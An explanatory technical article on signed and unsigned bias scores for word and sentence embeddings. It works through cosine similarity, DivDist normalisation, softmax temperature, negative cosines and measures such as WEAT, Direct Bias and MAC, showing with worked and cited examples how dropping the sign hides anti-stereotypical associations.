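# Signed and unsigned bias scores for embeddings: detecting anti-stereotypical associations

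## What a bias score for embeddings measures

An embedding represents a word, a sentence or an image as a list of numbers, chosen so that similar items lie close together. Search engines, recommender systems and language models use embeddings because computers can compare numbers far more easily than meanings. Embeddings are learned from large bodies of human writing and reflect associations in that writing, including those between occupations and social groups. In many embeddings, "nurse" lies closer to "woman" than to "man".

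A bias score measures the size of such an imbalance. A signed score also shows which group the word leans towards, while an unsigned score does not. An unsigned score therefore gives the same value to an embedding that links a word to a group against the usual stereotype (say, "nurse" closer to "man") and one that leans equally far the stereotypical way. "Directional" here refers to which group the association favours; research on bias amplification, a model's tendency to exaggerate imbalances in its training data, uses the word in another sense.

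Bias in embeddings could do harm in recruitment software. *Fine-Tuning Strategy, Not Just Data* (Yadav, 2026) describes how such software turns a CV and a job advertisement into embeddings and ranks candidates by how close the two are. Any associations between gender and occupation that the embedding model has learned therefore enter the ranking before any other rule applies. An employer would presumably want to know which candidates the bias pushes down, but an unsigned score gives only the size of the bias, not its direction.

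### Embeddings and cosine similarity

Embeddings are based on the idea that words with similar meanings tend to appear near similar words. Jurafsky and Martin's textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (2025) starts with the simplest version, which counts nearby words. In their Wikipedia counts, "data" appears near "digital" 1,683 times and "computer" appears near it 1,670 times. Using only those two counts, "digital" can be plotted on a graph as the point [1683, 1670] and "information" as [3982, 3325].

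The usual way to compare two such points is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between the arrows that run from the origin to each of them:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The top of the fraction is the sum of the products of the vectors' matching entries, and the bottom is the product of their lengths. For "digital" and "information", the top is 1683 × 3982 + 1670 × 3325 = 12,254,456, the lengths are about 2,371 and 5,188, and the cosine is about 0.996. The vector for "information" is more than twice as long because the word has more of these neighbours, but dividing by the lengths makes the cosine depend only on the angle between the vectors.

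Now compare "digital" with "cherry", using the neighbours "pie" and "computer" instead. "Cherry" has 442 and 2 of them, "digital" has 5 and 1,670, and the cosine falls to about 0.008. A cosine of 1 means that two arrows point the same way, 0 that they stand at a right angle, and −1 that they point in opposite directions. (Counts are never negative, so count vectors cannot go below 0. Learned embeddings can.)

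Practical embeddings replace raw counts with a few hundred numbers per word, which a training procedure produces by compressing the statistics of neighbouring words. None of these numbers has a readable label like "pie". Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, point out that the phrase "male nurse" is several times more frequent than "female nurse", since people tend to leave the expected case unsaid. Counting these pairs would therefore suggest that "nurse" leans male. The trained embedding puts "nurse" closer to female, because it draws on the wider range of words that appear near each word. The choice of method can therefore change the direction of a measured association, as well as its size.

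A cosine is hard to interpret on its own. Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*, warn that similarities between word vectors have no intuitive interpretation, and they rely on relative nearness instead. Yadav found that, within a single profession, men's and women's biographies had an average cosine of roughly 0.35 to 0.45 in LaBSE, a multilingual sentence-embedding model, and of 0.58 to 0.78 in models of the E5 family. Yadav attributes the difference to the overall geometry of the two families, not to bias. The scores that matter here therefore compare two cosines from the same embedding, such as how close "nurse" is to women and how close it is to men.

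### Word lists as stand-ins for groups

An embedding has vectors for words but not for social groups such as women and men, so researchers choose words to represent each group. In *Semantic Properties of Cosine Based Bias Scores for Word Embeddings*, Schröder, Schulz and colleagues (2024) give the example lists "she, female, woman" and "he, male, man", and ask that each word on one list have a counterpart on the other that differs only in the group. The word being tested, such as "nurse", is called the target word. Its association strength with women is its average cosine similarity to the words on the women's list, and its association strength with men is calculated the same way.

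Bias scores use lists of words rather than just "woman" and "man", mostly because words have several meanings. "Man" can also be an exclamation, a verb, or a word for people in general. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues say that finding "programmer" closer to "man" than to "woman" suggests a gender stereotype but is far from conclusive, and they use small sets of words to reduce the noise.

Bolukbasi and colleagues measured how noisy single pairs are. They asked crowd workers for words that are gendered by definition, such as "waitress", and kept the 50 most frequent suggestions for each gender. Then they checked whether each word lay closer to the correct half of a pair. This was true of 92% of the words with "she" and "he", but only 75% with "Mary" and "John". A word that lies closer to the wrong half gets a score with the wrong sign, so "Mary" and "John" gave the wrong sign for a quarter of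 the words.

Target words can come in lists too, to represent a concept rather than a single word. For example, "programmer, engineer, scientist" can represent one kind of work and "nurse, teacher, librarian" another. Targets can also be whole documents, such as job advertisements, because current models embed these as well and the same arithmetic applies.

The target must be a word that ought to be neutral, such as "nurse", which names an occupation open to anyone. "Aunt" lies closer to the women's list because of what it means, so its association needs no correction. Bolukbasi and colleagues add that "nurse" is fairly close to both "woman" and "man" because nurses are people, so closeness to "woman" is not bias in itself, but a difference between the two distances suggests bias.

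### Stereotypical, anti-stereotypical and neutral associations

The stereotype about nurses is that they are women. An association is stereotypical when "nurse" lies closer to the women's list, anti-stereotypical when it lies closer to the men's list, and neutral when it lies equally close to both. (Equal closeness is only one possible idea of neutrality. Another would compare the embedding with the actual share of women among nurses.)

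Here are three embeddings with invented numbers:

| Embedding | "nurse" and women's list | "nurse" and men's list | Difference | Size of difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.30 | +0.10 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.40 | −0.10 | 0.10 |
| C | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0 | 0 |

Embedding A follows the stereotype and embedding B opposes it, but the score in the last column does not distinguish them. Such a score is a magnitude measure, which gives the same value when the two groups trade places. It does distinguish both A and B from C, which is enough for some purposes. Schröder and colleagues count a neutral target as biased whenever it is closer to one group than to another, whichever group that is, so A and B are both biased by their definition.

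But in a recruitment system, all else being equal, A might favour women for nursing jobs and B might favour men. A comparison by magnitude would show no difference between them, so somebody who tried to fix A and ended up with B would conclude that nothing had changed.

A plus sign in the table means that an occupation leans toward women. This matches the stereotype for "nurse", but for "captain" a plus would go against it. Judging whether a lean is stereotypical therefore requires knowledge about people, which has to come from outside the embedding. Bolukbasi and colleagues got it by asking ten US crowd workers to judge each occupation. The ratings had a rank correlation of 0.51 with the embedding's ordering of the occupations. This is clear agreement, but the two can still differ on many individual occupations.

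Bias scores measured on real models can be positive or negative. Yadav used StereoSet, a collection of sentences that each come with a stereotypical and an anti-stereotypical completion, and subtracted the average similarity of the anti-stereotypical completions from that of the stereotypical ones. Six models and four categories (profession, race, gender and religion) gave 24 scores, eight of which were negative. The score furthest from zero was −0.0199, for religion in an E5 model further trained as a classifier, so dropping the signs would make it the most "biased" result in the set.

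The religion score is also unreliable because the category has only 79 candidate sentences. Six of the positive scores differed significantly from zero, but none of the eight negative ones did. Yadav's audit therefore does not prove that any of these embeddings has an anti-stereotypical bias. It does show that ranking scores by absolute value alone could easily put a noisy negative score at the top.

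"Anti-stereotypical" can also describe the text given to a model, and such text can reveal a stereotypical association in the embeddings. *Is She Even Relevant?* (2026) tests BERT, a language model that gives a word a different vector in each sentence. It reports how accurately the embeddings yield the gender of a person whose profession the sentence mentions. Accuracy was 82.55% when the gender fitted the stereotype of the profession and 43.71%, below the 50% expected by chance, when it did not. For the anti-stereotypical sentences, the embeddings therefore indicated the stereotypical gender more often than the gender given in the sentence.

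### Signed scores from the start

The first influential work on the subject used signed scores. Bolukbasi and colleagues worked mainly with an embedding trained on Google News articles, with 300 numbers per word. They subtracted the vector for "he" from the vector for "she" to get a direction, then measured how far each occupation lies along it. This measurement, called a projection, is positive on the "she" side and negative on the "he" side. "Homemaker", "nurse" and "receptionist" were at the "she" extreme, and "maestro", "skipper" and "protege" were at the "he" extreme. The order was much the same in an embedding trained on a web crawl with a different method, with a rank correlation of 0.81.

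"Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?" defines a summary score, Direct Bias, that averages the absolute values of words' cosines with a gender direction. For 327 occupations, the score was 0.08. "Nurse" and "skipper" both raise the score, but it doesn't show which way either word leans. This made sense because the aim was to alter the embedding until every neutral word was equally far from "he" and "she", so a lean in either direction was a fault.

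The other founding work drew on the Implicit Association Test from psychology, in which people sort words as fast as they can. They are quicker when the categories that share a key seem to belong together, such as flowers with pleasant words and insects with unpleasant ones. Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2017), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, adapted the test to embeddings, replacing reaction time with cosine similarity. Their Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) takes two lists of target words and two lists of attribute words, and yields an effect size between −2 and +2. A positive value means that the association runs in the direction the researchers predicted, while a negative value means, as Schröder and colleagues explain, that the stereotype is reversed.

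Caliskan and colleagues report ten tests, from flowers and insects to names and careers, and all ten effect sizes are positive, between 1.06 and 1.81. They had chosen associations that psychologists had already documented in people, and the embeddings reproduced all of them. This may be part of the reason later users paid little attention to the sign, since results that all have the expected sign differ only in size.

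Another analysis in the same paper did use the sign of the score. It scored 50 occupation words by their association with women and compared the scores with the percentage of women in each occupation in the United States in 2015, finding a correlation of 0.90. An unsigned score would have obscured this correlation by giving the same high scores to occupations dominated by men and those dominated by women.

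Researchers still use these tools on current models. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) uses WEAT to compare 20 job postings in "agentic" language (assertive, independent) with 20 in "communal" language (caring, cooperative). The agentic postings were closer to the male terms, with effect sizes for the job titles of 1.42 in Gemma-embedding and 1.45 in Qwen3-embedding. In *Guilt by Association*, Chen, West and Gonen (2026) used mainly the 2017 word lists to study what language models write, rather than embeddings. They labelled 124 concepts as female- or male-associated and found that the sign of a WEAT-style score matched every label.

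Recent work also uses absolute values. *Bi-directional Bias Attribution* (2026) describes a method for finding words that trigger stereotyped output. To check the selection, it takes each word's cosine with "male" and "man", subtracts its cosine with "female" and "woman", drops the sign and averages the results. Absolute values are adequate for this check, which only has to establish that the chosen words lean strongly towards one gender or the other. However, the signed difference computed for each word cannot be recovered from the average.

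## From vectors to a signed difference of group probabilities

Subtracting one cosine from another gives a signed score, but its size is hard to interpret because a gap of 0.08 may be large in one embedding and trivial in another. One remedy is to rescale the two association strengths into group probabilities, which sum to one, and subtract those instead. The signed difference, d, is the probability for the first group (women) minus the probability for the second (men). It ranges from −1, when men have all the probability, to +1, when women do.

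*Trustworthy Social Bias Measurement* (Bommasani and Liang, 2022) sets out most of this calculation in a framework called DivDist. DivDist computes an association strength for each group, normalises the strengths into probabilities, and then measures their distance from a reference distribution, which is the set of probabilities that would count as unbiased (half and half, for instance). The version published in 2024 has the same three steps. A distance has no sign, so a signed score keeps the first two steps and replaces the third with subtracting one group's probability from the other's.

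### Three ways to get association strengths

The simplest case is a static embedding, in which each word has a single vector. DivDist averages the vectors of the words on a group's list and takes the cosine between that average and the target word's vector. Bommasani and Liang use 20 words per gender, from "she" and "daughter" to "nieces" on the women's side. (One of the women's words is "femen", apparently a slip for "females", since "males" has the same place on the men's list.)

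This is slightly different from averaging the cosines word by word, and the difference can change the sign. Suppose that every word vector has length 1. The average of a list is then shorter than 1 because its words point in somewhat different directions, and it gets shorter as they scatter more. Taking the cosine with the average divides by that length, which magnifies the result more for the more scattered list. Suppose the women's average has length 0.6 and the men's 0.5, and a target word has average cosines of 0.22 with the women's words and 0.20 with the men's. The word leans towards women by average cosine. But its cosines with the two averages are 0.22/0.6 = 0.37 and 0.20/0.5 = 0.40, so it leans towards men by DivDist's method. The two lengths should be close if the lists are well matched, and then only words with scores near zero could change sign.

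Models such as BERT have no single vector for "nurse", since the vector changes with the sentence. Bommasani and Liang argue that it is a mistake to give such a model a single bias value without specifying a body of text, because BERT's gender associations will differ between the *New York Times* and a misogynistic forum. Their first solution is to collect every passage in a chosen corpus that contains the word, average the word's vectors over those passages, and use the average as a static embedding. They concede that averaging may distort the associations. For example, if half the passages put "nurse" near women and half near men, the average would fall in between and look neutral.

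Their other solution is a probe, a small classifier trained on the vectors. The steps are:

1. Sample passages that mention the target word, and have people mark which group, if any, each passage links it to.
2. Run the passages through the model and keep the target word's vector from each.
3. Train a linear classifier to predict the human label from the vector.
4. Apply the classifier to fresh passages and count how many it assigns to each group.

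The association strengths are the number of passages the probe assigns to each group, for example 60 to women and 40 to men. Bommasani and Liang chose a linear classifier, the simplest kind, to favour associations that are easy to extract from the vectors. Unlike the other two methods, a probe needs hand-labelled passages, but its numbers are easy to interpret because they count passages.

### Dividing by the sum

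Call the two association strengths a₁ and a₂. DivDist's default normalisation divides each by their sum:

p₁ = a₁ / (a₁ + a₂)

p₂ = a₂ / (a₁ + a₂)

The signed difference is d = p₁ − p₂. Since p₂ = 1 − p₁, this is the same as d = 2p₁ − 1, so with two groups p₁ alone determines d. Substituting the strengths gives

d = (a₁ − a₂) / (a₁ + a₂)

Suppose "nurse" has a cosine of 0.30 with the women's list and 0.22 with the men's. Dividing each by their sum, 0.52, gives p₁ = 0.577 and p₂ = 0.423, so d = p₁ − p₂ = 0.154.

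Here p₁ is the women's share of the sum of two cosines, so it is only loosely a probability. A p₁ of 0.577 does not mean that 57.7% of nurses are women, or that the model would write "she" 57.7% of the time. With a probe, p₁ would be closer to a probability, because it would be the fraction of classified passages assigned to women.

Dividing by the sum makes d depend on the ratio of the strengths. This works well for counts, because 600 passages against 400 show the same lean as 60 against 40. It works less well for cosines, because their general level varies between models for reasons that have little to do with bias. *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?* (2026) reports that in E5, 82.6% of the cosines between sentence pairs in a standard test set are at least 0.8. In such a model, "nurse" might have cosines of 0.86 and 0.78. The gap is still 0.08, but the sum is 1.64, so d drops to 0.049, about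 a third of its earlier value. Judged by d, E5 would seem much less biased than the other model, even though the gap is the same.

### Softmax and the temperature

The usual alternative is softmax, which raises e to the power of each strength before dividing by the sum. It comes with an adjustable number T, the temperature, that divides the strengths first:

p₁ = e^(a₁/T) / (e^(a₁/T) + e^(a₂/T))

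Subtracting p₂ and simplifying gives

d = tanh((a₁ − a₂) / 2T)

Here tanh is an S-shaped function that passes through zero, roughly equals its input when the input is small, and flattens towards −1 and +1. The formula depends only on the gap between the strengths, so cosines of 0.86 and 0.78 now give the same d as 0.30 and 0.22.

The size of d depends heavily on T. For a gap of 0.08, d is 0.040 at T = 1, 0.380 at T = 0.1 and 0.999 at T = 0.01. The same word in the same embedding can therefore look almost neutral or almost completely one-sided.

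With T at 1, the magnitude of d cannot exceed 0.76, because cosines only range from −1 to 1. Even a word with a cosine of 1 with one group and −1 with the other only reaches that limit. This narrow range is also a problem when training embedding models. *UniCLIP* (2022) explains that well-known image models divide the cosine by a temperature, usually below 1, to extend its range. E5's developers trained it with a temperature of 0.01, so 0.01 is a realistic value for T and arguably the natural one for E5.

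A low temperature can also make gaps of different sizes look about equally extreme. Chen and colleagues measured gaps in GloVe, a static word embedding, that averaged +0.073 for concepts with a female label and −0.038 for those with a male label. At T = 0.01, these gaps give d scores of 0.999 and −0.956, although the first gap is almost twice the size of the second. At T = 1, the scores are 0.036 and −0.019, which keeps the proportion but makes both look negligible. The embedding alone doesn't determine which temperature is better, so a published d from softmax should be accompanied by its T.

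Ranking words by d gives the same list at every temperature, because tanh always rises with its input. But softmax and division by the sum can rank words differently, because softmax depends on the gap between the two strengths and division by the sum depends on their ratio. Bommasani and Liang tested how much this matters by swapping softmax into their own measures. The 2022 version gives rank correlations with the default of 0.90 for two static embeddings, 1.00 for averaged BERT vectors and 0.79 for the probe. The correlation is probably lowest for the probe because its strengths are counts. At T = 1, softmax gives a d of practically 1 for both 60 against 40 and 55 against 45.

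Both normalisations also discard how strong the associations were. *Vision-Language Models Performing Zero-Shot Tasks Exhibit Gender-based Disparities* (Hall, Gustafson and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar problem with CLIP, a model that embeds images and text together. It notes that softmax can turn CLIP's cosines into probabilities when each image has exactly one correct label, but not when an image may contain several objects. Social groups are more like the second case, because a word can be close to both women and men, or to neither. "Nurse" with cosines of 0.30 and 0.30 gets the same half-and-half split as "gravel" with 0.02 and 0.02. That may be fine for measuring bias, since neither word leans towards either group, but d = 0 then doesn't distinguish a word with balanced ties to people from one with hardly any.

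### When a cosine is negative

As long as both strengths are positive, the choice of normalisation does not affect the sign of d. Dividing a₁ − a₂ by a positive sum preserves its sign, and tanh has the same sign as its input, so d is positive exactly when a₁ is larger than a₂.

DivDist requires non-negative strengths, and Bommasani and Liang defend dividing by the sum on the ground that the inputs are "generally/always non-negative". This is true of counts, but a cosine can be negative. The table gives four invented pairs of cosines, all with the same gap of 0.08 in favour of women:

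| Cosine with women's list | Cosine with men's list | d, dividing by the sum | d, softmax at T = 1 | d, softmax at T = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.049 | 0.040 | 0.999 |
| 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.154 | 0.040 | 0.999 |
| 0.03 | −0.05 | −4 | 0.040 | 0.999 |
| −0.05 | −0.13 | −0.444 | 0.040 | 0.999 |

With cosines of 0.03 and −0.05, the sum is −0.02. Dividing each cosine by this sum gives "probabilities" of −1.5 and 2.5, which add up to one but aren't valid probabilities, and a d of −4. The word leans towards women, but the score points towards men. The score is also far outside the range, so an analyst would probably notice it.

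The last row is worse because its error is harder to spot. Both cosines are negative, so the minus signs cancel in each fraction and the shares come out as 0.278 and 0.722. These look like valid probabilities, but the larger one goes to the group with the lower cosine. A program that only checks whether each share lies between 0 and 1 would miss the error.

How often this happens depends on the embedding. *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?* points out that if embeddings were spread evenly in all directions, the cosines of unrelated texts would cluster around 0, with typical deviations of about one over the square root of the number of dimensions. With 300 dimensions, that is about 0.06, so a cosine of −0.05 would be ordinary. Trained models spread their embeddings less evenly, and in a model like E5, where most cosines are high, negative values should be rare. So dividing by the sum keeps the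 right sign most reliably in the same models where it shrinks d the most.

There are some easy repairs. Setting negative cosines to zero is a poor one, since 0.03 and −0.05 become 0.03 and 0, and d jumps to 1. Adding 1 to each cosine before dividing works better. The strengths can then no longer be negative, and the formula becomes

d = (a₁ − a₂) / (2 + a₁ + a₂)

which gives 0.040 for 0.03 and −0.05, with the correct sign. For small cosines this is nearly the same as softmax at T = 1, and it makes everything look just as small. Softmax needs no repair, because e raised to any power is positive.

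### The raw cosine difference

Many researchers skip the probabilities and report a₁ − a₂ directly. *Personality Shapes Gender Bias in Persona-Conditioned LLM Narratives Across English and Hindi* (2026), which scores sentences in stories written by language models, calls this difference standard in embedding-based bias measurement. The difference can also be computed with images in place of word lists. *Vision-Language Models display a strong gender bias* (2025) compares the embedding of a statement about an occupation with the embeddings of two galleries of photographed faces, one male and one female, and takes the difference between the average cosines.

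The raw difference doesn't require a temperature, and it works with negative cosines. When only the direction matters, a normalised score seems to add little. Hall and colleagues, for example, used the raw difference to check whether a word's gender lean in a text embedding matched the direction in which image models performed better.

The weakness of a difference between cosines is its scale. In principle it can be as large as 2, but real differences are far smaller. The smallest that Chen and colleagues found among their labelled concepts, in either direction, was 0.003. A reader can't tell from the number 0.073 alone whether it is large.

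Comparing different kinds of bias is harder still. Ghai, Hoque and Mueller (2021) built *WordBias*, a tool for exploring associations with race, gender, religion and other categories side by side. They warn that a score of 0.3 for gender might mean a much stronger or weaker association than 0.3 for race, so the tool offers two ways to rescale the scores.

The scores for each category are stretched to fill the range from −1 to 1. This needs care because a single linear stretch moves the zero point unless the lowest and highest scores are equally far from it. If the raw scores run from −0.2 to +0.4, a word at +0.05 moves to −0.17 and changes sign.

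The other replaces each score with a percentile among the words that lean the same way. A value of 0.8 means 80% of the words on that side score no higher. This keeps the sign and is easy to explain, but it exaggerates small differences. As Ghai and colleagues acknowledge, if nearly all words score close to zero, a word with a negligible lean can still reach a high percentile.

### Relative norm distance

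Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues (2017), in *Word Embeddings Quantify 100 Years of Gender and Ethnic Stereotypes*, used straight-line distances instead of angles. They scale every word vector w to length 1, average each group's words into vectors v₁ and v₂, and compute

‖w − v₁‖ − ‖w − v₂‖

A positive value means that the word is further from the first group, and so leans towards the second. For a list of target words, Garg and colleagues add up the values. They report that it hardly matters whether one uses this measure or the cosine version. The two had a correlation of 0.998 for occupations and gender in the Google News embedding.

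That figure is reassuring about the order of the words, but less so about their signs. The squared distance from w to v₁ is 1 + ‖v₁‖² − 2(w · v₁), so the difference between the two squared distances is

(‖v₁‖² − ‖v₂‖²) + 2(w · v₂ − w · v₁)

The second part is twice the difference in average cosines. The first part depends only on the lengths of the group averages, so it is the same for every target word. If the lengths differ, the first part shifts every word's score towards the same group. This constant shift doesn't affect correlations, but it may change the sign of scores near zero.

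In the earlier example, the group averages have lengths 0.6 and 0.5, and the word has a slightly higher average cosine with the women's list (0.22 against 0.20). But its straight-line distance is 0.959 to the women's average and 0.922 to the men's, so it counts as closer to men. This shift was probably small in the data Garg and colleagues used, since occupations with about equal numbers of women and men scored near zero. Still, anyone who uses the score with new word lists should compare the two lengths first.

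Garg and colleagues also gave the size of the score a meaning by comparing it with census figures. Across the decades they studied, a score of −0.05 on their women-against-men scale corresponded to an occupation in which about 12% of workers were women. But this conversion would have to be recalculated for another embedding or another pair of groups.

### The log ratio

Valentini, Rosati and colleagues (2021), in *On the interpretation and significance of bias metrics in texts*, object that scores based on cosines have no transparent interpretation at all. Their alternative does without embeddings and counts words in the text itself. It takes the probability of finding a word near female words, divides it by the probability of finding it near male words, and takes the logarithm:

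log( p(word | female context) / p(word | male context) )

In Wikipedia, with a window of ten words, "nurse" scored 1.3159. Since e^1.3159 is about 3.73, "nurse" was about 3.73 times as likely to appear near female words as near male ones. A score of −1.3159 would mean it was 3.73 times as likely to appear near male words, and a score of 0 would mean it was equally likely to appear near either. None of the cosine-based scores has such a simple interpretation. A short formula also gives a confidence interval for each word from the counts.

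The misleading "male nurse" count that Bolukbasi and colleagues described is not a problem here, because "nurse" is associated with women, as expected, when the window is wider and the word lists are longer and include words like "she" and "her".

The disadvantage is that many words rarely appear near any word on either list, and the ratio of two tiny counts is unreliable. If one of the counts is zero, the logarithm is undefined. Embeddings are less affected because they also use indirect evidence. If "nurse" often appears near words that often appear near "she", the embedding will reflect that. Valentini and colleagues accept this trade-off and suggest adding synonyms to the lists. They also point out that, with embeddings, researchers cannot trace a bias to particular passages where the words occur together.

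The log ratio is closely related to d. Dividing the two probabilities for "nurse" by their sum gives shares of 0.79 and 0.21, so d is 0.58. In the softmax version, the logarithm of p₁/p₂ is (a₁ − a₂)/T. The raw cosine difference is therefore the log ratio multiplied by an unknown T, which makes its size hard to interpret. A gap of 0.08 means one group is 1.08 times as likely as the other at T = 1, but about 3,000 times as likely at T = 0.01.

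Unlike embeddings, language models produce real probabilities for the next word, so no temperature has to be chosen. Chen and colleagues applied a log ratio to these probabilities. After a sentence such as "Someone walked past a cosmetics store", they summed the model's probabilities for female words like "She" and for male words like "He", and took the logarithm of the female-to-male ratio. They then subtracted the same quantity for a plain sentence about someone walking down the street, because a model may favour "He" or "She" whatever came before. In Llama 3.1 8B, concepts with a female label in the background shifted the log ratio by +0.94 on average, and those with a male label by −0.53. Concepts meant to be neutral shifted it by +0.11, so zero was not quite the neutral point even after the subtraction.

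The signs of all these scores follow different conventions, and a plus in one paper can mean the same as a minus in another:

| Source | Score | A positive value leans towards |
|---|---|---|
| Ghai and colleagues | Cosine distance to group one minus cosine distance to group two | Group two |
| Garg and colleagues | Straight-line distance to group one minus straight-line distance to group two | Group two |
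| Hall and colleagues | Average cosine with men's terms minus women's | Men |
| Chen and colleagues | Average cosine with women's terms minus men's | Women |
| Valentini and colleagues | Log ratio, female contexts over male | Women |

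## What is lost when only the size is kept

DivDist's third step replaces the two group probabilities with their distance from a reference distribution. When the reference is half and half, the result no longer shows which group had the higher probability, whichever distance the analyst chooses.

### Why a distance from half and half has no direction

The two probabilities sum to one and differ by d, so

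p₁ = (1 + d) / 2

p₂ = (1 − d) / 2

The default in DivDist is the L1 distance, which adds up the absolute differences between matching entries. Each probability is |d|/2 away from one half, so the L1 distance is

|p₁ − 1/2| + |p₂ − 1/2| = |d|/2 + |d|/2 = |d|

Total variation distance is half of that, |d|/2, and the ordinary straight-line distance is |d|/√2. KL divergence, a measure from information theory, looks more promising because it uses logarithms and generally changes when its two distributions trade places. But its value here is

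½ [(1 + d) ln(1 + d) + (1 − d) ln(1 − d)]

and replacing d with −d only swaps the two terms in the brackets.

"Nurse", with cosines of 0.30 and 0.22, has a d of 0.154. Its L1 distance is 0.154, its total variation distance is 0.077 and its KL divergence is 0.012. Swapping the two cosines changes d to −0.154 but leaves all three distances the same.

Swapping the groups swaps p₁ and p₂, which changes d to −d but leaves a half-and-half split unchanged. Any measure that treats the two groups alike must therefore give d and −d the same value, making it an even function of d. Rescaling the result or taking its logarithm cannot recover the sign.

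Such scores are in regular use. *Thy algorithm shalt not bear false witness* (2020), which compares debiasing methods, includes a score called Relative Negative Sentiment Bias, for which the unbiased case is a uniform probability distribution.

Changing the reference changes what the sign means, but a distance still omits the sign. Suppose the reference for "nurse" is 90% women and 10% men. The L1 distance is then 2|p₁ − 0.9|, where p₁ is the embedding's share for women. This distance is 0.1 whether p₁ is 0.85 or 0.95, although the first embedding understates the share of women among nurses and the second exaggerates it.

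### The sign in DivDist's derivation

Bommasani and Liang set out to prove that DivDist includes several earlier measures as special cases, among them those of Caliskan and colleagues and Garg and colleagues. The earlier measures subtract one association strength from the other. Starting from the L1 distance to half and half, the proof arrives at

(a₁ − a₂) / (a₁ + a₂)

and concludes that DivDist recovers the earlier measures up to scaling. This is the formula for d, which can be negative. A distance cannot be, and DivDist's own definition requires a non-negative result.

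The explanation is in a footnote, which assumes "without loss of generality" that the first strength is at least as large as the second. Mathematicians use this phrase when the other case works the same way after relabelling, but relabelling the groups here loses the direction of the bias. Without the assumption, the result is |a₁ − a₂| / (a₁ + a₂), so DivDist recovers the earlier measures only up to scaling and sign.

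When the group labels are fixed, the assumption that each word is closer to the first group cannot hold for a whole list of words. If the first group is women, it holds for "nurse" but not for "carpenter". Relabelling the groups for each word would make every score positive, but it would hide the fact that the two words are associated with opposite groups.

### The case of "librarian"

The results that Bommasani and Liang publish do have signs, at least in the table they use as a basic sanity check. It covers six professions with a strong gender stereotype in the United States and measures each in six ways. Positive values lean towards women. These are the values for two of the professions:

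| Measurement | "nurse" | "librarian" | "librarian", size only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia passages, labelled by people | +0.373 | −0.105 | 0.105 |
| Wikipedia passages, counted automatically | +0.097 | −0.275 | 0.275 |
| word2vec (static embedding) | +0.119 | +0.177 | 0.177 |
| GloVe (static embedding) | +0.114 | +0.124 | 0.124 |
| BERT vectors from Wikipedia, averaged | +0.066 | −0.003 | 0.003 |
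| BERT vectors from Wikipedia, with a probe | +0.111 | −0.333 | 0.333 |

The automatic count uses three-sentence passages that mention the profession and contain words from only one gender's list. The scale seems to run from −0.5 to +0.5, since those are the values the human labels give "businessman" and "businesswoman". That range would fit p₁ − 1/2, which is half of d, so the +0.177 for "librarian" would correspond to a d of about +0.35.

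Of the 36 values for the six professions, 32 have the sign that the stereotype predicts. The other four are all for "librarian" and come from Wikipedia text. One of them, −0.003, is so close to zero that its sign means little. Bommasani and Liang explain that most of the librarians discussed in Wikipedia held high-ranking posts, such as Librarian of Congress, that in the past were held mostly by men. This is plausible, but they don't test it, for instance by leaving out the articles on these librarians. The human labels also support a male lean in the text itself, although a much weaker one than the automatic count suggests.

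The BERT probe's 0.333 for "librarian" is a link with men, but a reader who knows the stereotype and sees only the last column would probably take it as a strong link with women, three times as strong as the 0.111 for "nurse" by the same method. The word2vec and BERT values for "librarian" are 0.510 apart, but in that column the gap looks like a modest 0.156. An engineer who tried to correct the bias by moving "librarian" away from women's words would reduce it in word2vec and increase it in BERT.

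The sanity check depends on the signs of the scores. An unsigned value of 0.275 does not show whether an association matches a stereotype or runs against it, so DivDist as defined could not have passed or failed the check.

### Direct Bias

Direct Bias drops the sign openly. Its full formula, for n words and a gender direction g, is

(1/n) Σ |cos(w, g)|^c

where the exponent c sets how strict the score is. At c = 1 it averages the sizes. At c = 0, every word with the slightest overlap with g counts as 1, which might suit college admissions, where even a small preference for one gender would be unacceptable.

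The direction g is usually found with principal component analysis (PCA), which takes a set of word pairs such as "she" and "he" and finds the line along which their vectors vary most. PCA doesn't determine which end of the line is the women's end, and the absolute value is convenient because it is the same either way. But keeping the sign would only require checking which end "she" is nearer to.

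PCA can also pick the wrong line, a problem unrelated to the sign. Schröder, Schulz and colleagues (2021) show this in *Evaluating Metrics for Bias in Word Embeddings*, a longer draft of their 2024 paper. In a version of their example with numbers, the women's words have the vectors (−1, 2) and (−1, −2), and their male counterparts have (1, −2) and (1, 2). The two groups differ only in the horizontal direction, but the words vary more in the vertical direction, so PCA picks the vertical. A word that points straight up has an average cosine of 0 with both groups, yet its Direct Bias is 1, the maximum. A word that points left has an average cosine of 0.45 with the women's words and −0.45 with the men's, yet its Direct Bias is 0.

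Schröder and colleagues (the 2024 version) found something similar in a real model, BERT, where the directions of 25 word pairs had little in common. The line PCA fitted mainly followed two unusual pairs, and leaving them out gave a line that represented the other 23 better. Direct Bias can therefore get the size of a bias wrong as well as omit its direction.

### MAC

Mean average cosine similarity (MAC) fails for a different reason. Manzini, Lim and colleagues (2019), in *Black is to Criminal as Caucasian is to Police*, devised it to measure bias involving more than two groups, such as races or religions. Despite its name, it averages cosine distances, which are 1 minus the cosine, over all combinations of target words and attribute words. A MAC near 1 counts as little bias. For one target word and two groups, the formula is

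MAC = 1 − (a₁ + a₂) / 2

As Bommasani and Liang point out, MAC adds the two strengths, when the difference between them is what matters.

The three invented embeddings of "nurse" from the first section had cosines with the women's and men's lists of 0.40 and 0.30 for the first, 0.30 and 0.40 for the second, and 0.35 and 0.35 for the third. MAC is 0.65 for all three, so unlike |d|, it doesn't even distinguish the neutral embedding from the other two.

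Schröder and colleagues give examples in which MAC misses bias and others in which it indicates bias where there is none. If the vectors for "she" and "he" point opposite ways, "secretary" can have a cosine of 0.5 with "she" and −0.5 with "he", and MAC will still be 1, the score for perfect fairness. If "she" and "he" are 60 degrees apart and "secretary" lies midway between them, it leans towards neither, but MAC is about 0.13, which looks like severe bias. In a model such as E5, where nearly all cosines are high, MAC would be low for almost any word.

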